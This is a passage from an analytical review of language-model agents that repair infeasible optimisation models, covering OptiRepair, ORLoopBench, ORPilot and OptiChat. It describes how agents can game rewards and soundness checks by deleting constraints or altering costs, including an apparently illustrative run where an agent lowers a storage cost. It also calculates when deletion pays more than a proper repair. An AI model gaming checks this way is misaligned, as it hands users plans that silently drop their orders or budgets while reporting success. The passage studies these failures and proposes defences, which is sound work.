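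- The run is an illustration and not an actual log. Its average demand of 45 is outside the benchmark's range of 50 to 200, and its capacity is 44% of demand, where the saboteur's rule allows at most 10%. It reports passes on order variance and order smoothing, neither of which applies to this type of fault. The printed inventory-allocation rule would not have objected either, because the warehouse's stock was well above zero.

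The totals also suggest that the transcript is an illustration. If 45.2 is the retailer's average stock over the 16 periods, cutting the cost by \$5 saves \$3,616 even if the plan stays the same. The total should then fall from 12,487.3 to at most 8,871.3, but the total in the transcript is 11,832.1.

It is unclear from the text which explanation is right, and one odd example is not evidence that trained agents often tamper with costs. But Ao and colleagues present as a success an edit that their written rule appears to forbid. The rule is sound, and a program that compared every cost with the specification would have rejected the edit. Anyone who adopts the checks should confirm that this comparison runs.

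### Beyond a single supply chain

Ao and colleagues acknowledge that their faults are synthetic, their supply chains are simple lines, and their models are given exact future demand. Real models can contain several faults at once, and the list matching checks to faults does not cover combinations. Real supply chains also branch, carry many products and face uncertain demand. Uncertainty is a major reason for holding spare stock, so a check on stock levels serves a different purpose when demand is known in advance.

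They also accept that organisations with other priorities would need to customise the checks. Even the rule that storage gets cheaper upstream has exceptions. A food company, for example, may pay more for a central cold store than for space in its shops. Writing good rules for a new business requires people who know that business. *Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization (2025)*, a systematic review, reports that domain experts often have to review an optimisation model repeatedly to validate it. It found only nine studies focused on validation with language models.

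Checks are much easier to write when theory supplies the answer. A separate part of *ORLoopBench* by Ao and colleagues tests inventory decisions for which a formula gives the best choice. An agent cannot pass such a check by changing the problem, as long as the formula uses the original figures. Most planning models have no such formula, which is why companies use a solver.

*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) describes VRPCoder, which checks vehicle-routing programs for missing constraints by feeding them test plans. Some plans obey every rule and others break exactly one. The same method would work for the factory with the \$600 overtime budget. A plan for 100 regular and 45 overtime units meets demand and both capacity limits, but spends \$720 on overtime. If the repaired model accepts it, the budget constraint is missing or too loose.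 Whoever writes this test still has to know about the budget.

Li and Hai derive their checks from optimisation theory, so the checks do not depend on the conventions of any one industry. The problem description gives each number a role, such as a capacity, a requirement or a cost. Li and Hai change a number, solve the problem again, and test whether the answer responds as that role requires. For example, adding capacity must never make the best plan worse, and reducing all requirements to zero must reduce the cost to zero.

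One of their tests sets a resource to zero when that must make a correct model infeasible. In the factory, an overtime budget of zero leaves only the 100 regular units to meet demand for 110, so the correct model has no solution. A model without the budget constraint still returns OPTIMAL at \$1,160. The test therefore catches a deletion that received a perfect score when *Solver-in-the-Loop* compared objective values.

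Failing a test of this kind proves that the model does not follow the stated roles, but passing does not prove that it does. Li and Hai's tests raised no false alarms on 326 correct models. In their comparison, an earlier method flagged 54.9% of the same models. That method changes a number drastically and suspects a missing constraint if the objective moves by less than 5%, but a correct constraint often has room to spare. For instance, raising the factory's overtime capacity from 50 to 500 would not change the objective, since the plan uses only 10 units. Such false alarms are dangerous in a repair loop because they prompt the agent to change a correct model.

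Avoiding false alarms means missing many faults. Li and Hai introduced core formulation errors, and their tests detected 56.1% of them. The tests cannot show whether a constraint is present if it never restricts the plan in any of the trials. Many of the tests also have preconditions, and when no trusted formulation is available, the program has to confirm these on the suspect model. Deleting a constraint may then prevent the test that would have revealed the deletion.

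The guarantee also depends on reading the problem description correctly, which Li and Hai leave to a language model when no human annotations exist. They reviewed the flagged models that had still produced the right objective value and traced only 23.2% of the flags to real structural defects. Much of the remainder came from misreading the text. The tests also cannot detect that \$60 should have been \$600 if the description contains the same typo.

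Xu, Wang and Dinh (2026), who work at Amazon, study planning in which several parties must agree on shared decisions while keeping their data and constraints private. They argue for validating generated optimisation agents within that joint process as well as individually. A supplier's model might pass all its own checks and still schedule deliveries that the buyer cannot receive.

Language models can also write the checks. *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models (2025)* presents a team of agents that turns a problem description into tests. It evaluates the tests by mutation testing, which introduces small errors into an optimisation model to see whether the tests fail. The framework scored well, though Li and Hai object that such schemes rely on one language model to certify another.

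A company could use mutation testing before trusting any checks, whoever wrote them. The company would take a correct model, delete one constraint at a time, and record which deletions the checks miss. For *OptiRepair*'s wrong-sign problems, where cost consistency is the only check that applies, every deletion that left the model solvable would pass.

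## Second view: reward the right repair, not only feasibility

A training reward influences which repairs an agent tries, whereas a soundness check is applied only after the agent has made a repair. The reward can also use better information, because each training problem comes with a known correct repair. The hope is that an agent trained this way will still repair problems correctly when the correct repair is not known.

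In both papers by Ao and colleagues, however, the printed rewards still pay well for deleting a constraint.

### What an unsound repair earns

In *OptiRepair*, Ao and colleagues add a soundness score to the feasibility score of +100 or −50. A plan that passes every applicable check gains 50 points, an OPTIMAL plan that fails one loses 25, and an infeasible model gets no soundness score. The totals are:

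- +150 for a feasible and sound repair
- +75 for a feasible but unsound repair
- −50 for a model that is still infeasible

Suppose an agent can delete a constraint, which is certain to give a feasible but unsound plan. Or it can attempt a proper repair, which succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves the model infeasible. The proper repair has the higher expected reward only if

$$150p - 50(1-p) > 75, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 0.625.$$

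The best general-purpose models in the paper repaired 42.2% of the problems soundly, so an agent with that success rate would earn more by deleting. If an unsound repair earned $u$ points instead of 75, the threshold would be $(u+50)/200$:

| Reward for an unsound repair | Success rate at which a proper repair pays more |
|---|---|
| +75 | above 62.5% |
| 0 | above 25% |
| −50 | any rate above zero |

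The same threshold would appear in training that compares eight attempts at a problem. Suppose one attempt deletes a constraint and the other seven either succeed soundly or stay infeasible. Unless at least five of those seven succeed, the deletion scores above the group's average and training makes deletion more likely.

An agent with 20 steps can also try a proper repair first and delete a constraint only if that fails. This earns $150p + 75(1-p)$ on average, more than either choice alone. But at the last step, deletion earns 125 points more than leaving the model infeasible. If the organisation's requirements really contradict each other, no proper repair exists and deletion earns the most from the start. Scoring unsound repairs at −50 would remove that advantage but would give the agent no reason to prefer stopping. The agent will prefer stopping only if an unsound repair earns less than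 an infeasible model.

These figures assume that the checks catch the deletion. If the checks miss it, as they can when an agent deletes the links between stages, the agent earns the full 150, and no proper repair earns more.

A reasonable argument for partial credit is that sound repairs may be rare early in training, and if all eight attempts at a problem score −50, the model learns nothing from it. A feasible but unsound plan is also an intermediate step in *OptiRepair*, since a second model then tries to improve it. But a repair that loosens the right constraint slightly too far gets the same 75 points as one that discards a customer's order.

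### Two models, two rewards

The paper presents those totals as the reward for a whole episode, but it describes different rewards for training its two models. The first model restores feasibility, and its reward formula covers feasibility, diagnosis and speed. The second responds to failed soundness checks, and its reward is pass or fail. An unsound plan and an infeasible model both count as failures under this second reward, as in the last row of the table.

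Ao and colleagues justify this split by warning about joint models that delete cost constraints, but they don't train a joint model to test this. The split also doesn't remove the incentive to delete constraints, because the first model makes the edits that restore feasibility and its reward has no soundness term. If it deletes a constraint, the second model has to detect the loss from the check results.

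Soundness does enter the first model's training, through the examples it imitates. Before each round of reinforcement learning, the model generates 32 attempts per problem and learns to imitate the shortest one that reaches OPTIMAL and names at least half of the conflicting constraints. For lead time errors and capacities set too low, Ao and colleagues replaced attempts that failed the soundness checks with the known correct repair. The share of sound repairs rose from 6% to 64.5% for lead time errors and from 27% to 61.3% for capacities set too low.

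That is the best evidence in either paper that training can favour sound repairs. The authors credit reinforcement learning with the gains, though no experiment separates its effect from the filter's. For the other faults, keeping the shortest successful attempt may favour deletion, because deleting a constraint doesn't require guessing how far to loosen it.

### The repair task in ORLoopBench

The repair problems in *ORLoopBench* have no soundness checks like those in *OptiRepair*. Ao and colleagues instead name three safeguards against shortcuts: a penalty for edits outside the IIS, a measure of diagnostic accuracy, and a comparison of objective values.

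The main test covers nine types of fault in linear programs, with 50 problems of each type. A separate set contains mixed-integer programs from ten areas, including nurse scheduling and vehicle routing. Every action uses up a step, even a request for information.

Some faults are there to defeat simple habits. In one type, the saboteur lowers a variable's upper limit from 100 to 40, and the IIS names a constraint that depends on the variable but not the limit itself. Another type hides a second conflict behind the first. In a third, several repairs restore feasibility but only one keeps the original objective value. The paper's example has three options:

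- relaxing one constraint by 10%, which lowers the objective by 5%
- relaxing another by 5%, which lowers it by 15%
- rewriting a third constraint, which leaves it unchanged

The answer key accepts only the rewrite.

Models also used constraint names as a shortcut. In early trials, they appeared 15% more accurate because they picked constraints with "key" or "target" in the name, words the benchmark tended to use for the important constraints. Ao and colleagues switched to random names for three of the nine fault types, but the faulty constraint in a sample training record for another type is still named "c_key_upper".

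### Relaxing and deleting earn the same

The reward in *ORLoopBench*, which the first *OptiRepair* model shares, is

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{outcome}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{diagnosis}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{efficiency}}.$$

The outcome term is again +100 or −50. The diagnosis term is the percentage of the true IIS that the agent named, and the efficiency term is −1 per step. An edit to a constraint outside the IIS subtracts a further 20 points.

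Take the factory that can make 100 units but has minimums of 60 and 50. Two agents each retrieve the IIS and name all three conflicting constraints. In the second step, one lowers the second minimum to 40, the correct repair, and the other deletes it:

| Part of the reward | Relax to 40 | Delete |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome, 0.5 × 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Diagnosis, 0.3 × 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Efficiency, 0.2 × (−2) | −0.4 | −0.4 |
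| Edit outside the IIS | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 79.6 | 79.6 |

The pseudocode in the appendix scores efficiency differently, awarding up to 10 points for an early finish. The two agents still tie, with 89.8 each for the final step.

The pseudocode also appears to contain a mistake. It tests whether the edited constraint is in the IIS after the edit, but an OPTIMAL model has no IIS. Taken literally, the rule would deduct 20 points from every successful repair, whether the agent relaxed the constraint or deleted it. Elsewhere Ao and colleagues describe the penalty as applying to edits outside the current IIS, which makes more sense. Their training figures support that reading. The average reward reached 74.2, while the literal rule would give at most about 59 at the reported diagnostic accuracy, assuming one score per attempt.

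Even in its sensible form, the penalty doesn't apply to the deletion that restores feasibility. An edit outside an IIS leaves every member of that IIS in place, so the model stays infeasible. The edit that produces OPTIMAL must therefore change something in the current IIS, and such edits aren't penalised.

This makes one of the paper's claims puzzling. Ao and colleagues write that without the penalty, models often reached OPTIMAL through indirect fixes that masked the root cause. An edit outside the IIS could do that only if the agent's list were incomplete, for instance because it left out limits on variables. The penalty can then also punish the right repair. If the saboteur has lowered a variable's limit, the agent would lose 20 points for editing that limit but none for deleting the constraint named in the IIS.

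The penalty is still useful for discouraging needless damage along the way, such as deleting an unrelated customer order before finding the real conflict. How much it helps is unknown, because the paper reports no training run without it. The only experiment on the reward's weights varies the share for diagnosis. Raising it from 20% to 60% increased diagnostic accuracy from 54.2% to 65.3%, at the cost of more steps. (The text gives 30% as the final choice, but the published model's scores match the 40% row exactly.)

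Diagnosis is a weak guard against deletion because the agent receives the IIS from the solver and can repeat it. The formula also doesn't penalise wrong names, so listing every constraint in the model would score 100% on diagnosis. In the paper's run on the factory problem, the trained agent named only the faulty constraint, the second minimum. Under the printed formula, that answer gets a third of the diagnosis points and a total of 59.6, while copying the whole IIS would have earned 20 points more.

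Deletion even has a small advantage over relaxation, because it can't fail by loosening the constraint too little. In a sample of 100 failed repairs by the trained model, 18 failed that way even though the agent had picked the right kind of edit. A successful relaxation earns no more reward than a successful deletion, so the agent gets nothing extra for taking that risk.

### Paying for the right objective value

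Ao and colleagues' objective-preservation score separates the two factory repairs, but they use it to grade the benchmark and do not include it in the printed reward. The correct repair costs \$240 and the deletion \$120, so the deletion scores 0.5. A repair needs 0.95 to count towards the headline recovery rate, yet the deletion would have earned the full reward in training.

The obvious change is to give the +100 outcome reward only when the objective is also within 5%, and −50 otherwise. The correct repair would still score 79.6, while the deletion would drop to 4.6. This is easy to do in training because the saboteur starts from a working model whose objective value is known. It would also separate the three repairs in the earlier example, which the current reward scores the same if all three constraints belong to the IIS. However, a deletion that leaves the current objective value unchanged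 would still get the full reward.

A reward could compare the agent's edit with the expected fix, which is already in the training data. The sample record for reinforcement learning, for example, includes "RELAX(d2, 15)". Requiring an exact match would be too strict, because some problems have several acceptable repairs. Comparing edits would still be better than applying a fixed penalty to every deletion. That penalty would wrongly punish an agent for removing a constraint the saboteur had added, and an agent could easily avoid it by raising a limit so far that it never matters.

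The trained agent rarely makes crude deletions. It brings 95.3% of the linear problems to OPTIMAL within five steps and within 5% of the original objective, so few of its edits can have changed the objective substantially. The printed reward can't explain this behaviour, because it doesn't distinguish such edits from correct ones.

Imitation is a more likely explanation. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from 696 successful repairs by three larger models. The larger models were prompted to apply the smallest relaxation and to "prefer relax over drop when possible". Reinforcement learning changed fairly little. In a test on 200 problems, adding it raised recovery within five steps from 91.5% to 92.0% and lowered diagnostic accuracy from 68.0% to 66.0%. In *OptiRepair*, Ao and colleagues likewise call its direct effect marginal, though it helped the model generate better examples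 for the next round of imitation.

The agent's preference for relaxing constraints may come from its teachers, and the reward does nothing to preserve it. *ORLoopBench* also drops the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Longer training on the same reward could therefore weaken the preference without lowering the score.

The simulator used for training without a solver accidentally favours relaxation. It assumes that relaxing a constraint succeeds 90% of the time and dropping one succeeds 70% of the time, so the expected outcome reward is 42.5 points for relaxing and 27.5 for dropping. An agent later trained with a real solver would usually get no such advantage from relaxing.

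### Rewards for individual steps

A reward at the end of an attempt doesn't show which steps helped. Ao and colleagues therefore train a separate model to score each step. Its training labels follow a simple order:

| What the step does | Label |
|---|---|
| Reaches OPTIMAL, or leaves a smaller IIS than before | 1.0 |
| Otherwise, names at least one constraint from the true IIS | 0.5 |
| Otherwise, asks for information | 0.2 |
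| None of these | 0 |

On the same 200 problems, adding these scores to imitation training raised diagnostic accuracy from 68.0% to 72.7%. Recovery within five steps rose from 91.5% to 92.0%, a difference of one problem. Adding a staged training schedule instead raised recovery to 95.0% but left diagnostic accuracy at 68.0%. Step scores therefore seem to help an agent identify the conflict, though one comparison of this size is modest evidence.

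The labels don't help the agent choose between relaxing a constraint and deleting it. A deletion gets the highest label, just as a correct repair does, if it reaches OPTIMAL or leaves a smaller conflict.

The size of the IIS is also an unreliable sign of progress. If an agent correctly resolves a three-constraint conflict and the solver then finds another with five, the IIS has grown even though the model is closer to working. That step scores 0.5 if the agent also named a relevant constraint and 0 otherwise. The benchmark deliberately includes problems with hidden second conflicts, so its step labels can undervalue the right first move in the problems where guidance would help most. The saboteur's changes are recorded, so a label could instead reflect whether the step undid one of them.

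### Rewards for writing a model from scratch

Some systems that turn a plain-language problem into an optimisation model are trained in a similar way. Ao and colleagues mention SIRL, which uses feedback from a solver as a reward, and OR-R1, which continues reinforcement learning at test time. Such a system can omit a constraint as easily as a repair agent can delete one, and whether the omission lowers its reward depends on what the trainer compares.

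If the reward only requires code that runs and returns OPTIMAL, an agent can leave out a difficult constraint without losing reward, and sometimes gains reward by doing so. It has less code to get wrong, and the resulting model is less likely to be infeasible. When the correct answer to a problem is INFEASIBLE, only wrong models can earn this reward.

Comparing the objective value with an answer key is much better. In the overtime example, a writer that omits customer demand loses the reward, and if the match must be close, so does one that omits regular capacity. But a writer that omits the overtime budget still gets the right total, so it receives the same reward as one that wrote the complete model.

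When there is no answer key, a trainer might reward agreement among several attempts. This works if the mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. If most attempts overlook the same sentence in the problem description, they agree on the wrong objective value, and the reward favours them over the minority that got it right.

A trainer that has the correct model can do better by solving both models on several sets of figures. In the overtime example, a second run with demand at 145 would expose the missing budget, because only the correct model would be infeasible. The same comparison would work for repair agents, but it would require more solver runs per attempt and catch only omissions that affect the result on at least one of the chosen sets.

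## Third view: limit what the agent may change

A reward can discourage an agent from deleting constraints, but the agent can still delete them if it has the drop action. A more direct approach is to remove that action, or to fix in advance which constraints the agent may change. Software teams do something similar when they let an agent edit a program but not its tests.

Researchers have proposed dividing the work between two models, restricting edits to named constraints, and using an optimiser to find the smallest change. Each helps in some cases, but someone still has to decide which constraints may be relaxed, and a restriction that protects a mistyped figure pushes the agent towards changing a correct one.

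### Two models, one list of actions

Ao and colleagues split *OptiRepair* into a feasibility model and a soundness model partly because they worry that a joint model could delete cost constraints. They also note that the split would let a company keep the feasibility model and replace only the checks and the soundness model with its own.

To measure what each model contributes, Ao and colleagues swapped in two commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on the 284 test problems:

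| Feasibility model | Soundness model | Feasible | Feasible and sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | 97.2% | 81.7% |
| Trained | Claude Opus 4.5 | 97.2% | 69.4% |
| Trained | GPT-5.2 | 96.8% | 68.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Trained | 55.6% | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Trained | 63.0% | 55.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.5% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 53.5% | 42.3% |

Replacing the trained feasibility model lowered the share of sound repairs by 26 to 37 percentage points, and replacing the trained soundness model lowered it by 12 to 13. A second pair of models, trained from a different starting model, showed the same pattern.

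So both trained models are useful. But the table includes no jointly trained model, so it doesn't test the claim about joint models. The May 2026 version of *ORLoopBench* doesn't test it either, because its single repair model is not subject to soundness checks.

The last two rows, where one commercial model does both jobs without special training for either, are the closest thing to a test of combining the roles. About 90% of Claude Opus 4.5's feasible repairs were sound, compared with 84% for the trained pair. These figures show no sign that combining the roles causes trouble, but the evidence is weak because Opus restored feasibility in only a third of the problems, and those were probably the easier ones.

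The table also contains a result that the paper doesn't explain. Opus restores feasibility in 33.5% of problems when it does both jobs, but in 55.6% when the trained soundness model follows it. The feasibility model works first, so the choice of soundness model should hardly matter. Opus doesn't seem to break feasible models when it acts as the soundness model, because the trained feasibility model's rate stays at 97.2% when Opus follows it. The 22-point difference is larger than the whole effect the paper attributes to the trained soundness model.

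Dividing the work would limit deletion only if the two models had different permissions. *OptiRepair* uses one prompt that describes both phases and gives a single list of actions, including dropping constraints and changing objective costs. So the feasibility model can delete a contract, and the soundness model can lower a storage cost, as in the run with the retailer's \$8.

The list also has no action for adding a constraint. If the feasibility model drops one, the soundness model has no listed way to restore it, even when a failed check points directly to the missing constraint. *ORLoopBench* has a restart action that returns the agent to the original broken model, and giving the soundness model a similar action would be an easy improvement. A stricter design would also prevent the feasibility model from changing the objective and the soundness model from deleting anything.

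The sequence of work is also a problem. Ao and colleagues describe the feasibility phase as independent of any industry. But the feasibility model determines whether an order is cut, and that choice requires knowing whether the customer will accept a smaller one, which is industry knowledge. By the time the soundness model starts, any cut is already in the plan.

### Editing named constraints

In *ORLoopBench*, Ao and colleagues favour small edits to named constraints over regenerating the whole model. In their tests, regenerating the model often produced one that could be solved but had the wrong objective value. *OptiChat* similarly contrasts a system that answers every query by writing new code with one in which the language model calls predefined functions.

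If the agent changes only the constraints in a named group $D$, any plan the solver returns still satisfies every constraint outside $D$. For example, if the agent edits two of the 350 constraints in a supply-chain model, a reviewer can read those two and know that the other 348 still hold. After a complete rewrite, the reviewer has to check all 350.

The repair actions in *ORLoopBench* also can't change the objective, so an agent can't tamper with costs there. Ao and colleagues say that this kind of repair preserves the original objective. The formula does stay the same, but its value can still change, because a looser constraint can lead to a very different plan. In their sample of 100 failed repairs, seven restored feasibility but changed the objective value by more than 20%.

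A single command can also change many constraints. In *OptiRepair*'s sample run, each capacity constraint's name ends with its period, as in "capacity_e1_t1". The agent relaxes "capacity_e1", and the command apparently applies to every period. A drop command that worked the same way would remove 16 limits at once, so a reviewer should count the changed constraints rather than the commands.

A restricted list can also leave out the edit that the correct repair needs. In *OptiRepair*, four of the ten fault types are mistakes in the coefficients inside a constraint: missing arrivals, a wrong coefficient, a wrong sign and a wrong period. No action listed for the agents changes these coefficients, so an agent that correctly diagnoses a reversed sign has no listed way to correct it.

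The trained pair still gets credit for sound repairs on about 90 of the 110 test problems with these faults. The number may be a little lower, because the scores by fault type imply a slightly higher total than the headline result. If the list is complete, none of those repairs restored the original constraint, so the agent must have loosened or deleted something and still passed the checks. Alternatively, the benchmark's program may accept an edit that the paper doesn't mention. Readers need to know which explanation is right before treating the 81.7% as a rate of correct repairs.

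*ORLoopBench* avoids this gap with its rewrite action, which can correct a sign. But an agent can also use that action to replace a budget constraint with a condition that is always true. A compromise would be to let the agent change only a single coefficient, with the old and new values recorded for review.

### Removing the drop action

Taking away the drop action is the simplest restriction, and it stops the crudest deletions. But the agent can still relax a limit so far that it no longer matters, so the restriction also needs a cap on the size of each change.

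A cap can do harm, as in the case of the factory with the mistyped overtime budget. The factory must supply 110 units, its regular shift can make 100, and someone has typed \$60 where management allowed \$600. Suppose the agent may change any limit by at most 20%. It could then cut demand by 6.25 units (5.7%) or raise regular capacity by 6.25 units (6.25%). But it could not raise the budget even to the \$160 that today's plan needs, because that is an increase of 167%. Typing errors often change a figure by a factor of ten, so they are the mistakes that such a cap is most likely to stop the agent from correcting.

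A ban also blocks correct deletions. In 56 of the 284 test problems, spanning two fault types, *OptiRepair*'s saboteur adds constraints. Without the drop action, an agent would have to loosen these constraints until they had no effect, and a cap would often prevent that.

### Locked constraints

A company can lock particular constraints instead of removing an action everywhere. Someone marks the constraints that express physics, law or a contract, and the editing program blocks changes to them. cvxgrp's *cvxpyrepair*, a software package that repairs convex optimisation problems (a class that includes linear programs), does the opposite. The user gives its repair function a problem and a list of the parameters that may change. This default is safer because a constraint nobody thought about stays as it was.

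In the factory, the planner might lock demand because customers have signed contracts, and lock regular capacity because the plant can't make more. The IIS contains only those two constraints and the budget, so the agent has to change the budget. If the planner locks the budget as well, no permitted edit can restore feasibility, and the agent has to report failure. The best argument for locks is that the company finds out when its requirements contradict each other, instead of unknowingly receiving a plan that violates one of them.

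But a lock protects a constraint even if its figures are wrong. Suppose the \$60 budget is wrong, and the finance department locks it but leaves the other two constraints, which are correct, open. The agent can then reach OPTIMAL only by changing a correct constraint, either promising customers 6.25 fewer units or adding 6.25 units of capacity that don't exist.

This could happen often on the problems in *OptiRepair*. In seven of the ten fault types, covering 198 of the 284 test problems, the mistake is in a stock equation, a capacity limit or a link between stages, all of which a planner might reasonably lock as physical facts. With a lead time error, for example, the IIS contains stock equations and caps on backorders. If the equations are locked, the agent can loosen only the caps, and the repaired plan makes customers wait for goods that are missing because of a modelling mistake.

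The lock should protect the physical fact rather than the code, which may describe it incorrectly. A better lock would forbid the agent from loosening a constraint but allow it to propose a correction with a supporting document, which for the stock equation might be the supplier's delivery schedule. This requires the same record-keeping as checking constraints against a specification.

### The smallest relaxation

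Ao and colleagues suggest dividing the work further, so that the language model identifies the faulty constraint and an optimiser computes the smallest valid adjustment. This would help with the 18 failures in their sample of 100 where the agent had loosened a constraint too little, but not with the 22 where it had picked the wrong constraint.

The optimiser can also choose the constraints itself. If each constraint has the form $g_c(x) \le b_c$, the problem becomes

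$$\text{minimise } \sum_c w_c s_c \quad \text{subject to } g_c(x) \le b_c + s_c, \;\; s_c \ge 0,$$

where the slack $s_c$ is the amount by which constraint $c$ is loosened and the weight $w_c$ is the penalty for each unit of loosening. A locked constraint simply gets no slack. The original costs are absent at this stage, so the solver can't abandon a customer's order just because filling it is expensive. Once it has found the smallest relaxation, it can look for the cheapest plan that the relaxation allows.

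In the factory, let $s_D$ be the cut in demand, $s_R$ the increase in regular capacity and $s_B$ the increase in the overtime budget. A dollar buys one sixteenth of a unit of overtime, and the factory is 6.25 units short, so any repair must satisfy

$$s_D + s_R + \frac{s_B}{16} \ge 6.25.$$

With equal weights, the smallest relaxation changes demand or regular capacity by 6.25 units. Relaxing the budget instead would mean raising it by \$100. The solver compares dollars directly with units of product, so it changes a correct figure and leaves the mistyped budget alone.

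If the agent then breaks the tie by cost, it will cut demand and deliver less than customers need, because that plan costs \$1,060 and the one with imaginary capacity costs \$1,122.50.

The answer depends on how the modeller measures the change:

| Measure of the change | Smallest relaxation |
|---|---|
| Sum of changes, budget in dollars | demand or regular capacity, by 6.25 units |
| Sum of changes, budget in hundreds of dollars | budget, by \$100 |
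| Sum of squared changes, budget in dollars | demand and regular capacity, by about 3.1 units each, and budget, by 19 cents |
| Sum of percentage changes | demand, by 6.25 units |
| Number of constraints changed | any one of the three |

Writing the budget in hundreds of dollars makes the solver choose the right constraint, even though nothing about the factory has changed. Using percentages removes this dependence on units but still gives the wrong answer, for the same reason the 20% cap did.

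Letting the optimiser adjust coefficients as well as limits can produce stranger repairs. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* gives a formula for this. It starts from a chosen plan $\hat{x}$ and looks for the smallest change to the constraint parameters that makes the plan feasible:

$$\min_{(A', b')} \; \lVert (A', b') - (A, b) \rVert_p \quad \text{subject to } A'\hat{x} \le b', \;\; (A', b') \in \Theta,$$

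where $A$ holds the coefficients, $b$ the limits, and $\Theta$ is the set of parameter values that the modeller allows.

The correct plan of 100 regular and 10 overtime units costs \$160 in overtime. Suppose $p = 2$, so that the formula measures ordinary straight-line distance. If every coefficient in the budget constraint may change, the smallest repair barely changes the budget (to \$60.01) or the price of overtime (to \$15.90). It makes the plan fit almost entirely by adding a term that credits the overtime budget with 99 cents for every *regular* unit the factory makes, and the constraint no longer makes sense. A modeller can prevent this by defining $\Theta$ so that only the limit may change, but that is again a decision about what to lock.

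### Deleting as few constraints as possible

The last row of the table corresponds to another standard idea, the minimum-weight IIS cover. A cover is a group of constraints that includes at least one member of every IIS, so deleting it normally restores feasibility. Let $z_c$ be 1 if constraint $c$ is in the group and 0 if not. The cheapest cover solves

$$\text{minimise } \sum_c w_c z_c \quad \text{subject to } \sum_{c \in I} z_c \ge 1 \text{ for every IIS } I.$$

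Here $w_c$ is a fixed penalty for deleting a constraint. It doesn't depend on the constraint's units, so writing the constraint in dollars or hundreds of dollars gives the same result. A large model can have too many IISs to list, but a solver can find the same group if each constraint has an on-off variable that deletes it and the solver minimises the total penalty for deletions.

With equal weights, this method tends to delete constraints that take part in many conflicts. Suppose a plant can make 100 units in total, and someone types minimums of 600 and 400 for its two products instead of 60 and 40. Each minimum conflicts with the capacity limit by itself, so there are two IISs and the limit is in both. Deleting the limit restores feasibility, while the correct repair has to change both minimums. The smallest cover therefore removes the limit, and the repaired plan has the plant making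 1,000 units. Shared limits on machines, trucks or staff are especially likely to be deleted this way because so many other constraints depend on them.

### Weights from people who know the business

Defenders of minimal relaxation have a good reply to these examples, which is that nobody should use equal weights. People who know the business can say what each violation would cost. In the factory, the planner would lock regular capacity, since no penalty makes an impossible shift possible. For the other two constraints, the solver raises the budget instead of cutting demand whenever

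$$100\,w_B < 6.25\,w_D, \quad\text{that is,}\quad w_D > 16\,w_B.$$

The penalty for an undelivered unit has to exceed the penalty for \$16 of overspending, which is what it costs to make that unit on overtime. If each missing unit costs \$40 in contract penalties and each dollar over budget counts as \$1, cutting demand carries a penalty of 250 and raising the budget a penalty of 100, so the solver raises the budget.

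The weights matter even when no one sets them openly. In MOID, the system that the routing paper describes, a language model writes the program that scores how badly a plan violates the constraints. The system then offers a range of compromises between that score and route cost. But the scoring program already fixes how many minutes of lateness count as much as one overloaded van. A transport manager should check that ratio before comparing the compromises.

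Well-chosen weights show how harmful it would be to break each requirement, which is what a company needs to know when its requirements really do conflict. But a model can also be infeasible because someone mistyped a figure, and the weights don't show how likely that is. For example, a legal spending limit should have a very high weight. If a clerk left a zero off the limit, that weight would make the solver keep to the wrong figure and cut customers' orders instead.

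In the factory example, the weights happen to identify the constraint with the missing zero, but they don't give the correct budget. Someone still has to look up the approved figure or ask the person who set it.

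## Fourth view: leave the choice of constraint to people

Suppose the factory's overtime budget really is \$600 and customers now order 145 units. Every figure in the model is correct, but the factory can't make that many units within the budget. The company has to deliver 7.5 units fewer or spend \$120 more, and the model contains no basis for choosing between them.

This is the strongest case for leaving the choice to a person. A soundness check compares a repair with the requirements, but here one of the requirements has to change. Rewarding the correct repair doesn't help either, because there isn't one. Locks and weights help only if somebody has already decided which constraints the agent may relax. A planner can also ring the customer and ask whether 7.5 units could arrive next week, an option that appears in none of the constraints. If the budget has to rise, the finance director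 can approve the \$120, which an agent can't obtain by editing the number in the model.

### Retry, or stop and tell the user

*ORPilot* calls a conflict in the user's own requirements or data "problem infeasibility". The software should report this kind of conflict instead of retrying. A conflict caused by a modelling mistake is "formulation infeasibility".

The paper proposes a small classifier to tell the two apart before the retry loop starts. It would learn from the solver's status codes, the structure of the constraints and features that a language model extracts from the problem description. Another agent would then find the conflicting constraints and explain them in plain language. The paper says these capabilities "are needed", but it doesn't report building or testing either.

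Such a classifier may be hard to build. Both kinds of infeasibility produce the same solver status, so the classifier has to compare the optimisation model with the user's description, which the language model may already have misread. *ORPilot* also discusses an agent that would check optimal solutions against the description. Preliminary experiments suggested that this agent would cause more trouble than it saved unless it was carefully tuned.

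If the classifier labels a modelling error as a real conflict, the user reads an unnecessary message. Labelling a real conflict as a modelling error is worse, because the loop then keeps rewriting the model until it stops without a solution or accepts a version that has lost a requirement. Doubtful cases should therefore go to the user.

The agent should also tell the user about the mistyped \$60 budget. By the paper's definition, this is problem infeasibility, since the data leave no solution and rewriting the model can't help. If the agent reports that a \$60 overtime budget conflicts with an order for 110 units, someone in finance may well notice the missing zero.

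*ORPilot* consults people before it writes a model. An interview agent asks one question at a time and then shows the user a summary to correct. In one test, the agent assumed that storage limits and several prices and costs varied over time, and the user corrected it. But the interview comes before the user supplies the data files, so it can't reveal that the orders in those files exceed capacity.

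### Talking through the conflict

*Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* presented a chatbot that explains conflicts to users in 2023, and *OptiChat* describes its current version. *ORPilot* is therefore wrong to claim that no tool of its kind yet does this. An expert writes the optimisation model, and the people who use it ask the chatbot questions in plain language. If the model is infeasible, the chatbot computes an IIS, explains the conflict and suggests figures to change. The language model is prompted to suggest only figures that can change in practice. For example, a company can hire more workers, but it can't alter the weight of a molecule.

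The user then chooses which figure to adjust. The tool adds slack to that figure alone, and the solver finds the smallest change that restores feasibility. The tool doesn't delete constraints, because each one reflects something important and the user can act on a specific change. If the user picks a figure that is normally fixed, such as a machine's processing time, the tool first shows a warning.

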